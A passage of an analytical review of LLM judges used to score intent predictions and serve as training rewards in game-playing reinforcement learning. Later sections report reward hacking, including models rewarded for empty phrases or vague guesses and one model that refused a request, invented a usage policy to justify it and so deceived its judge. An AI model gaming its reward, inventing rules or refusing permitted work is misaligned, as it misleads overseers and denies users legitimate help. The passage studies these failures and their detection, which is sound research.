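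Averaging over a few orders helps and takes fairly little extra computation. Compared with one reading in the usual order, averaging over ten different orders improved the correlation with human scores. Three orders gave 70% of that gain and five gave 87%, while ten readings in the same order gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones, and the gains were largest for judges with a strong bias. For the intent judge, four rotations of the list would put each band in each place once, but would require four short judgments instead of one.

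Li and colleagues advise against random orders because these usually reduced agreement with people. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues used single readings, whereas averaging over several orders partly cancels out preferences for different positions.

Changing the prompt was less effective. Xu and colleagues estimated how strongly a description's place affected the judge's choice, and compared several prompts with the original:

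| Change to the prompt | Strength of position bias, original = 100% |
|---|---|
| Write the descriptions as prose instead of a list | 121% |
| Tell the judge to ignore the order | 99% |
| Show the judge its earlier score and ask it to score again | 94% |
| Have the judge check the options step by step | 92% |
| Add worked reference points at both ends of the scale | 66% |

Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on the bias, while the reference points removed about a third of it. If the note is "block the diagonal", the intent prompt could use the guess "build a diagonal" as an example of a 0.0 and a full paraphrase as an example of a 1.0.

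The order of the criteria also affects scores when a prompt asks for several ratings at once. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's average score depended on its place in the list, by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. This could affect M3-Bench, whose judge gives eight ratings in one answer, but not Strat-Reasoner, whose judge gives one score at a time.

### Rewording the instructions

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five wordings of the same instructions on several tasks. In the one that resembles intent scoring, the judge rates from 1 to 5 how much a prediction's content overlaps with a reference text. A language model wrote four of the wordings by paraphrasing the original, and people confirmed that the meaning stayed much the same.

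Agreement between the five wordings was low on this task. The average kappa was 0.39, and individual judges ranged from 0.23 for a Qwen3 model to 0.54 for GPT-4o. Judges given the same prompt five times reached 0.89, and people given the varied instructions reached 0.80, though both figures cover a mixture of tasks.

No wording was best in every case, so researchers can't solve the problem by finding the right one. Combining scores from different wordings helped. On the overlap task, scores from the original wording correlated at 0.42 with human scores. The correlation rose to 0.61 when Subasic and colleagues used the majority score across wordings, or the average when there was no majority. They didn't test scoring five times with the same wording, so part of the gain may come from repetition.

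Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated the effect of rewording from the variation between repeated runs. They took the difference between how often a judge gave the same verdict under two wordings and how often it did so when it read one wording twice. When Qwen3-32B rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, for example, it repeated its rating 97.6% of the time with the same wording but only 70.4% of the time with a new one, a drop of 27.2 percentage points.

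The average drop on this five-option task was 18.1 points, compared with 3.4 to 5.7 points on three tasks where the judge had only two options. An intent judge has more than five options, so rewording will probably change its exact score often, if only slightly.

Qwen3-8B repeated its own rating just 72.8% of the time, so it had less agreement to lose when the wording changed. Its agreement fell by only 16.8 points, less than the larger Qwen3 model's, but this may not mean it is less sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the drop for any judge that repeats its own rating less than 90% of the time.

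Strat-Reasoner uses the same wording throughout training on each game, so rewording doesn't add noise to the training. But a conclusion about which player predicts better may hold for only one wording. When Subasic and colleagues ranked four models by how correct their answers were against a reference, 43.3% of the models' positions changed between wordings, though for one set of conversations the ranking never changed. Researchers who compare players by their intent scores should check that the ranking stays the same with two or three other wordings.

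### One intent written five ways

The players' phrases can vary too. Suppose O's note is "block the diagonal at (0,2)", and X makes one of five guesses. In the last column, "measured" means that somebody has tested a similar change on another judging task:

| Version | Guess | Fair score | How a judge would react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "block the diagonal at (0,2)" | 1.0 | Expected: top of the scale |
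| Paraphrased | "stop X's diagonal by taking the top right corner" | 1.0 | Measured: usually high, with exceptions |
| Padded | "block the diagonal at (0,2), since blocking the diagonal is what matters now" | About 1.0 | Measured: length can change scores. The direction here is only expected |
| Negated | "not block the diagonal at (0,2)" | Near 0 | Measured: a clear penalty, but its size varies |
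| Generic | "make a strong move" | 0.3 or less | Expected: too high |

The evidence on paraphrases is fairly reassuring. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) used a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to decide whether answers to questions meant the same as reference answers. In preliminary tests, its accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average from that of a Qwen3 model almost 60 times larger. The small model was usually stricter and tended to reject rewordings that weren't obvious, so a player that describes the corner in an unusual way might lose points for a correct guess.

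Paraphrasing can make a judge less reliable when it scores on a scale than when it answers yes or no. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested four judges on texts they had rewritten without changing the meaning. Paraphrasing was generally among the changes that the judges handled best, especially when they only had to answer yes or no. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored ten paraphrased essays from 1 to 6, it gave only four the expected score. Ten essays are too few to estimate how often this happens.

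Padding could raise an intent score, because judges tend to score longer answers higher, as Xu and colleagues note in their summary of earlier work. It could also lower the score by making a guess look less like a short note. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a simple test for a preference for length, which repeats some of a response's sentences. The repetition adds no information, so the longer version should never score higher. An intent test could write the guess twice for the same purpose.

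Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on negation in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*. They gave seven models pairs of Wikipedia passages that were identical except for one sentence, and asked for a similarity score from 0 to 100. The difference was an inserted negation, a replaced name, or a swap of "and" and "or". All seven models lowered the score most for the negation and least for the swapped conjunction.

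A judge should therefore score the negated guess below the paraphrase, but perhaps not low enough. Pairs of passages scored higher the more text they shared. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly perfect scores to 19-sentence passages even when a negation reversed the middle sentence. A negation should matter more in an intent, which is only a few words long, but the negated guess still contains every word of the note. Players are also more likely to reverse an intent by writing "build" instead of "block", a kind of change that Aksoy and colleagues didn't test.

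They also found that GPT-4o's scores clustered at the edges of the bands in the prompt. For negated sentences, 78% of its scores were 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76. If the intent judge's scores clustered the same way, many would be 0.3, 0.6 or 0.8, where the Strat-Reasoner bands overlap.

The forecast for the generic guess is the least certain. "Make a strong move" contains almost no information, but it doesn't contradict the note either. A judge that mainly checks for contradictions could give it a middling score, above that of a specific but wrong guess, and training on such scores could teach players to be vague.

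Researchers could test this directly by taking 50 notes from each game, writing all five versions of each, and having the judge score every pair ten times. This would require only 2,500 short judgments per game. A good judge would give the first three versions nearly the same score, keep the negated one below 0.3, and never score the generic one above the paraphrase.

### When one model writes and judges

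Self-preference is a judge's tendency to give higher scores to text from its own model family. Xu and colleagues cite several studies of it and summarise an explanation by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), who argue that judges prefer text with low perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the text's n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

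If a model assigns each token in a phrase a probability of 0.5, the phrase has a perplexity of 2. If it assigns each token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. A model usually assigns low perplexity to its own text and to text from closely related models. On this account, the judge favours familiar wording and can do so without recognising the author.

Shared beliefs could have a similar effect. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges became much less reliable, because they relied on their own knowledge instead of the reference. Common changes to the prompt didn't solve the problem. In Kuhn poker, a confused player might bet with the king and write the note "bluff with the king". If the opponent guesses "betting the king for value", the guess is sensible but doesn't match the note. A judge that relies on its own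 knowledge of poker may still give the guess a high score, and an opponent from the same model family as the judge is likely to make that guess.

In Strat-Reasoner, the player that guesses, the player that writes the note and the judge all come from Qwen3-4B. If the judge gives higher scores to familiar wording, it will probably inflate both players' scores about equally. A player from another model family would then be at an unfair disadvantage under the same judge.

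The two players probably share stock phrases, which is a separate problem. Replacing the judge wouldn't help, because even a perfect judge should give a high score when both players use the same phrase. The players train separately, but their training includes a type of penalty that normally keeps a model close to its starting point, so they may well keep many of these phrases.

The same problem probably affects LLM-Hanabi. Liang and colleagues don't say which models played together, but they report one game score per model from five-player games, which strongly suggests that each team consisted of five copies of one model. A high first-order score would then show that a model interprets its own hints well, but perhaps not other models' hints. The unnamed judge could also be related to one of the 14 models, and GPT-4.1 led DeepSeek-R1 by so little that even slight self-preference could have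 decided first place.

He et al. reply that short paired statements and a separate judging context leave little room for such effects. This answers the concern about self-preference well, because a few words contain little style to favour, and judging whether two phrases match depends less on taste than judging which answer is better. But the reply doesn't address shared phrasing, which arises before the judge reads anything. The similarity of six judges' scores for one pair doesn't address it either, since all six would reward a shared stock phrase.

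### A test with two model families

To check for these effects, researchers could have players from two families write notes and guess each other's intents in the same positions. Here are some invented average scores from a single judge:

| Who guessed | Notes by Qwen | Notes by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Guesses about a player from the same family score 0.77 on average, and guesses about a player from the other family score 0.67. Each family appears equally often in both averages, so the 0.10 difference can't arise just because one family guesses better or writes clearer notes.

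The researchers would then need to find out what causes the 0.10 gap. They could have people and a judge from a third model family score the same pairs. If the gap shrank, the original judge's self-preference would be a likely cause. They could also have another model rewrite every note and guess in a fixed form that gives only the square and the purpose. If that reduced the gap, shared wording would account for at least part of it.

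A gap that survived both checks could mean that models from one family understand each other better, or that they share stock explanations. Forecasts of the hidden card in Kuhn poker could help distinguish the two. If players scored higher on intent with their own family but were no better at forecasting its cards, they would probably be predicting their opponent's written explanations rather than its actual reasons for betting.

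## Using the score as a training reward

A judge's mistake in scoring intent distorts comparisons between players. In Strat-Reasoner, it also affects what the players learn, because they train on the score.

### From a score to a change in the player

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program gives each answer a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. The size of the adjustment depends on the advantage, which is how much better an answer did than a baseline. A negative advantage makes an answer less likely.

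Strat-Reasoner takes its baseline from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model answers the same prompt several times and each answer competes with the group's average. He and colleagues first let the two players finish a game. A program then goes back to each turn and has the player answer it again, which produces a small group of answers to the same position. The judge scores each answer's form against what the opponent wrote and did in the original game. If S is an answer's CoT score, its CoT advantage is:

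CoT advantage = (S − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The game itself provides another advantage. R is the sum of the rewards a player collects from this turn to the end of the game, such as 1 for winning at tic-tac-toe, −1 for losing, or 1 for each card successfully played in MiniHanabi. The baseline is the average for the same role over the whole training batch:

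return advantage = R − mean of R in the batch

Training uses a weighted sum of the two:

total advantage = return advantage + 0.2 × CoT advantage

If X wins a game of tic-tac-toe and the average return for X in the batch is 0.4, the return advantage is 0.6. A CoT advantage of 1 raises the total advantage to 0.8, and one of −1 lowers it to 0.4. If every game in the batch ended in a draw, the return advantage would be close to zero, and the judge's score would determine almost everything the player learned.

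The extra answers cause a problem for the next-move comparison, because the opponent never replies to them. Suppose X holds the top left corner. In the original game, X took the top right corner and O blocked the row at (0,1). When the program samples the turn again, X takes the bottom left corner instead and predicts that O will block the column at (1,0). This is a good prediction, but the judge will probably give it a low score because it compares it with (0,1). The comparison therefore favours answers that repeat the original move, even when another move is just as good. He and colleagues also don't explain which game return belongs to an extra answer whose move was never played.

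### Two answers in a group

He and colleagues use groups of two, which has a consequence they don't mention. Call the higher score a and the lower score b. Their mean is (a + b)/2, so each score is (a − b)/2 away from it. The standard deviation is (a − b)/2 if the program divides the squared distances by the number of scores, and (a − b)/√2 if it divides by that number minus one. The better answer's advantage is therefore one of these:

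((a − b)/2) / ((a − b)/2) = 1

((a − b)/2) / ((a − b)/√2) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

The gap between the scores cancels out, and only their order is left:

| Scores of the two answers | CoT advantages | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 1 and −1 | 0.2 and −0.2 |
| 0.81 and 0.80 | 1 and −1 | 0.2 and −0.2 |
| 0.80 and 0.81 | −1 and 1 | −0.2 and 0.2 |
| 0.80 and 0.80 | None | None |

With the other standard deviation, every 1 becomes 0.71 and every 0.2 becomes 0.14. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) also point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that when there are two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. Their paper is mainly about rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, but CoT scores don't depend on those answers.

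The widths of the scoring bands can still affect the direction of the signal, because they can change which of two averages is higher, but they no longer affect its strength. If two answers differ in only one match, the widths have no effect.

A tiny judging error can reverse the signal. If the judge gives the worse answer 0.82 instead of 0.80, it outscores the better answer's 0.81 and gets the full positive advantage. Random errors partly cancel out over many turns. In the earlier example, the worse of two similar turns got the higher CoT score 42% of the time. At that rate, the better answer's average advantage would be 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, which is weak but has the correct sign.

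A small but consistent preference is more harmful. Suppose the judge always scores "block the diagonal" 0.03 higher than "stop the diagonal", which changes the CoT score by 0.01. Whenever two answers differ only in this word, the one with "block" gets the full advantage, so the player learns to write "block". That habit would be harmless, but a slight, consistent preference for vague guesses would teach the player to guess vaguely just as strongly.

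A tie makes the formula 0/0. The version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds a small constant to the denominator, so a tie gives an advantage of zero. The paper by He and colleagues gives no such constant, no minimum gap and no rule for ties. A constant of 0.000001 would fix ties but not near-ties. A constant of 0.1 would shrink the advantage to 0.05 for scores of 0.81 and 0.80, but only to 0.8 for scores of 0.90 and 0.10. The training limits how far each update can move the player, but this slows down good and bad updates alike.

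### Why divide at all

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that the division keeps advantages comparable between prompts whose rewards have different ranges. The division loses no information when there are two answers and each is either right or wrong, since any gap between their rewards is 1. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) dispute the common belief that GRPO needs large groups for stable training. Larger groups improved performance only slightly in tests by He and colleagues, but required much more computation.

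With decimal scores, there is a good case for subtracting the mean without dividing. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group scored 0, 0.5 and 1 with a group scored 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing gives both groups similar advantages, and removing the division led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes training that slightly lowers the reward for longer answers. When all the answers in a group were correct, dividing turned these slight differences into full-sized advantages, and training drifted towards slightly shorter answers.

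In Strat-Reasoner, subtracting the mean alone would give advantages of ±0.005 for scores of 0.81 and 0.80, and ±0.4 for scores of 0.90 and 0.10. The paper doesn't test this. It does test raw CoT scores as advantages, which made training unstable and the results worse. But raw scores also lack a baseline, and because they are never negative, even a prediction scored 0.1 becomes more likely. The experiment therefore shows that the scores need some kind of adjustment, but it doesn't show whether that adjustment has to include the division.

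### Evidence that the signal helps

The trained players did well against opponents that follow fixed programs. The table shows scores on a 100-point scale, with results for moving first before the slash and for moving second after it. The tic-tac-toe opponents choose moves by simulating 100 or 1,000 games. *MARSHAL* is a rival method that trains the same base model by self-play, without a judged intent score.

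| Game | Base model | MARSHAL | Strat-Reasoner | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, 100 simulations | 65.2 / 69.6 | 73.5 / 81.6 | 90.8 / 81.8 | 88.8 / 89.7 |
| Tic-tac-toe, 1,000 simulations | 66.8 / 69.0 | 76.1 / 81.2 | 77.6 / 73.1 | 82.1 / 87.1 |
| Kuhn poker | 70.7 / 70.2 | 75.1 / 73.9 | 94.0 / 90.5 | 77.7 / 86.6 |
| MiniHanabi | 58.5 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 86.0 |

Strat-Reasoner outperformed the base model in every comparison and MARSHAL in all but one, where it moved second against the stronger tic-tac-toe program. Part of its lead may come from specialisation, because He and colleagues train a separate player for each role and test it in that role.

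These results measure how well a model plays and don't show whether it understands its opponent. The opponents in the two competitive games are programs that write no notes, and the one in Kuhn poker plays an optimal strategy. Predicting the intent of an opponent using that strategy brings no extra profit, so a player can score well against it just by avoiding mistakes.

The best evidence for the judged score comes from MiniHanabi, where He and colleagues removed it from the reward but kept the prompt that makes players fill in the form. Without the score, the player didn't rise above the baseline. This suggests that writing predictions is not enough without rewarding them. Still, training on the game alone achieved surprisingly little, given that MARSHAL reached 77.1 without any judge, so the judged score may be making up for a weakness in the rest of the method.

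He and colleagues also varied the weight of the CoT advantage in MiniHanabi, where the highest possible return is 4:

| Weight | Best return during training | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.188 | 2.150 |
| 0.2 | 2.384 | 2.367 |
| 0.3 | 2.320 | 1.812 |

At 0.3, the player's return ended more than a fifth below its best. He and colleagues think the player concentrated too much on matching its partner's immediate reasoning and neglected the game. That would fit a player that had learned to get high scores from the judge, but ordinary instability could produce the same curve. They report no repeated runs and don't show how the CoT scores changed. If those scores had kept rising while the return fell, the first explanation would be much more convincing.

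No run replaces the judge with a better, worse or random one, so the experiments can't show how much its accuracy matters. A random judge would be a particularly useful control, because its signals would average out to zero. If players trained with it did nearly as well, the gains would have to come from something other than accurate judging. Another run could drop the intent match and have a program check the two move comparisons, to test whether judging intent contributes anything.

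### How to raise the score without understanding more

A player could learn to make generic guesses. Suppose O has three plausible aims in a certain position and is equally likely to write down each one. A guess that names one of them scores 0.9 if it is right and 0.1 if it is wrong, while "make a strong move" always scores 0.3. If the program samples one guess of each kind and the other two matches are equal, this is what happens on average:

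| Guess | Average intent score | How often it scores higher | Average CoT advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names one aim | 0.37 | 1/3 | −0.33 |
| "Make a strong move" | 0.30 | 2/3 | 0.33 |

The judge gives the specific guess a higher average score, but training favours the generic guess because it wins more often. In groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the winning margin, so only the frequency of wins matters. Subtracting the mean without this division would favour the specific guess.

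Hedges such as "To complete a row or diagonal" work in a similar way. A hedge that always gets a middling score scores higher on average than a specific guess that is wrong more than half the time. Against an optimal Kuhn poker player, the guess "value bet" is usually right, so training would instead give the player being trained more incentive to hide its doubt.

Besides making generic guesses or hedging, a model could raise its score by using stock phrases that both players share. He and colleagues don't report whether any of these became more common during training. Counting them before and after would be a simple check.

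### Models that learned to exploit their judges

Other training experiments show that models do find such weaknesses. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model trained on problems with known answers ended up writing only phrases such as "Thought process:". The judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, consistently rewarded these phrases even though it compared each response with the correct solution.

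In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) investigated which of a judge's weaknesses a model exploits first. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a judge as the only reward source, and tracked 14 kinds of empty answer. For each kind, they multiplied how often the model wrote it before training by how often the judge accepted it. For example, if 2% of the 256 answers in a training step are a lone "{" and the judge accepts 60% of these, the model gets about three undeserved rewards in that step.

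The model exploited the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. The kind of answer with the highest product always came first, while the kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The researchers had to plant the empty answers in earlier training data because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses were empty answers. The model did not exploit the judge in control runs without planted answers.

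Generic statements of intent may be a bigger risk, because a model can write "to win the game" without any planted examples. Even if the judge only occasionally scores such guesses well, they could earn many undeserved rewards early in training.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where real attempts usually fail. In a group of eight, an accepted answer has an advantage of 2.47 if the other seven are rejected, but only 0.35 if six of the others are also accepted. In a group of two, the advantage is always the same size, but an empty answer still wins more often when real attempts fail. In intent prediction, the hard problems are positions in which the opponent's aim is hard to guess.

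A judge that reasons before it scores may not solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on scores from small Qwen3 judges and checked the results with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. When the small judges scored directly, as Strat-Reasoner's judge does, their scores rose during training while the larger model's started to fall. Giving these judges rubrics written by the larger model didn't prevent this.

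Models trained with reasoning judges also got high scores from the larger model, partly by deceiving it. One learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. It won around 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A high score from a second judge is therefore useful evidence of quality, but not proof. These judges had no reference answers, and a short note leaves much less room for such tricks.

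Liu and colleagues also used probability-weighted scores, which break many ties. In Strat-Reasoner's groups of two, these scores would turn even the smallest difference in probability into a full-strength advantage, so using them would make sense only without the division.

### Weak rubrics and possible remedies

A model can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model trained on medical questions with its untrained version. Strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kind of judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The rubric had omitted things that matter in a good answer. The intent rubric has a similar gap because it doesn't define "main intent".

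Averaging creates another weakness in the CoT score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a model can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. One remedy in the paper is to group criteria so that an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion in the group. An intent reward could similarly use the lowest of the three matches instead of their mean.

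Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria during training so that the model can't adapt to a fixed list, while *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training. Blocking one exploit at a time is less promising. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one kind of empty answer, and each time the model exploited another kind.

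Researchers also need to detect when a model starts exploiting the judge. *Rubric Dropout* has a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers every 20 training steps, and measures how much the training judge overrates them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) build known biases into a judge. This lets them see when a model starts to exploit a bias and test whether a monitoring agent detects it from the training logs. A similar test for Strat-Reasoner could add 0.1 to the score of every generic guess and record how soon the player starts writing such guesses.

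### Training on questions about minds

Even an accurate reward might teach a player only habits specific to its training game. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on questions about what characters in stories and conversations believe. A program checked the answers, so there was no judge to exploit. Training on one set of conversations raised accuracy on similar questions from 27.0% to 91.5%. On OpenToM, a collection of stories that no model had trained on, accuracy was 59.2% before training and between 56.9% and 61.8% afterward, whichever mixture of training data was used.

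A model trained on Hi-ToM, a set of stories about nested beliefs, answered 94.2% of fourth-order questions correctly but only 73.3% of first-order ones. A fourth-order question asks what one character thinks that another thinks that a third thinks that a fourth believes. It should be much harder than a first-order question, so the result strongly suggests that the model used a shortcut.

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that the answer in Hi-ToM is nearly always where the object was when the first character named in the question left the scene. This shortcut alone answers 99% of third-order and fourth-order questions correctly. Four of the eight collections they examined had shortcuts, including all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training.

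Reinforcement learning on OpenToM, a collection without known shortcuts, gave better results. It raised a model's accuracy from 67.5% to 70.4% on a set of unfamiliar conversations and from 62.0% to 71.0% on ExploreToM, another collection of stories. The larger gain is weaker evidence because ExploreToM has shortcuts. Training on ExploreToM itself lowered accuracy on Hi-ToM from 43.6% to 35.3%.

So the poor transfer in the earlier study probably came more from the training data than from reinforcement learning or small models. Zhong and colleagues also found that questions about intentions are less prone to shortcuts than questions about beliefs, which is encouraging for intent prediction. But their questions had fixed correct answers, whereas Strat-Reasoner uses notes from a player that shares its opponent's stock phrases, and those shared phrases could provide another shortcut.

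### Transfer to unseen games

He and colleagues tested their players on a larger game related to each training game. Players trained on tic-tac-toe played Connect Four, those trained on Kuhn poker played Leduc hold'em (which has more cards and a second betting round), and those trained on MiniHanabi played a bigger version called SimpleHanabi.

| New game | Base model | MARSHAL | Strat-Reasoner |
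|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, 10 simulations | 63.2 / 57.0 | 67.0 / 69.9 | 70.4 / 70.3 |
| Connect Four, 100 simulations | 62.8 / 58.4 | 70.7 / 67.0 | 75.9 / 69.3 |
| Leduc hold'em | 61.4 / 56.2 | 66.4 / 69.2 | 70.1 / 66.6 |
| SimpleHanabi | 55.5 | 65.7 | 68.6 |

Strat-Reasoner's players did better than the base model in every new game, so they learned more than the moves of the games they trained on. However, in SimpleHanabi, MARSHAL gained more than three quarters as much without an intent judge. Looking for lines and blocking threats helps in both tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and a player can do this without thinking about its opponent's mind. Xie and colleagues note in their hide-and-seek study that better answers don't necessarily show that a model has worked out an opponent's changing state.

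The results also don't include intent scores for the new games. A more direct test would have players forecast the hidden card in Leduc hold'em, against opponents with different betting habits, before and after training on Kuhn poker. If players learned to read opponents from training on the judged score, their forecasts should improve more than those of players trained with a random judge.
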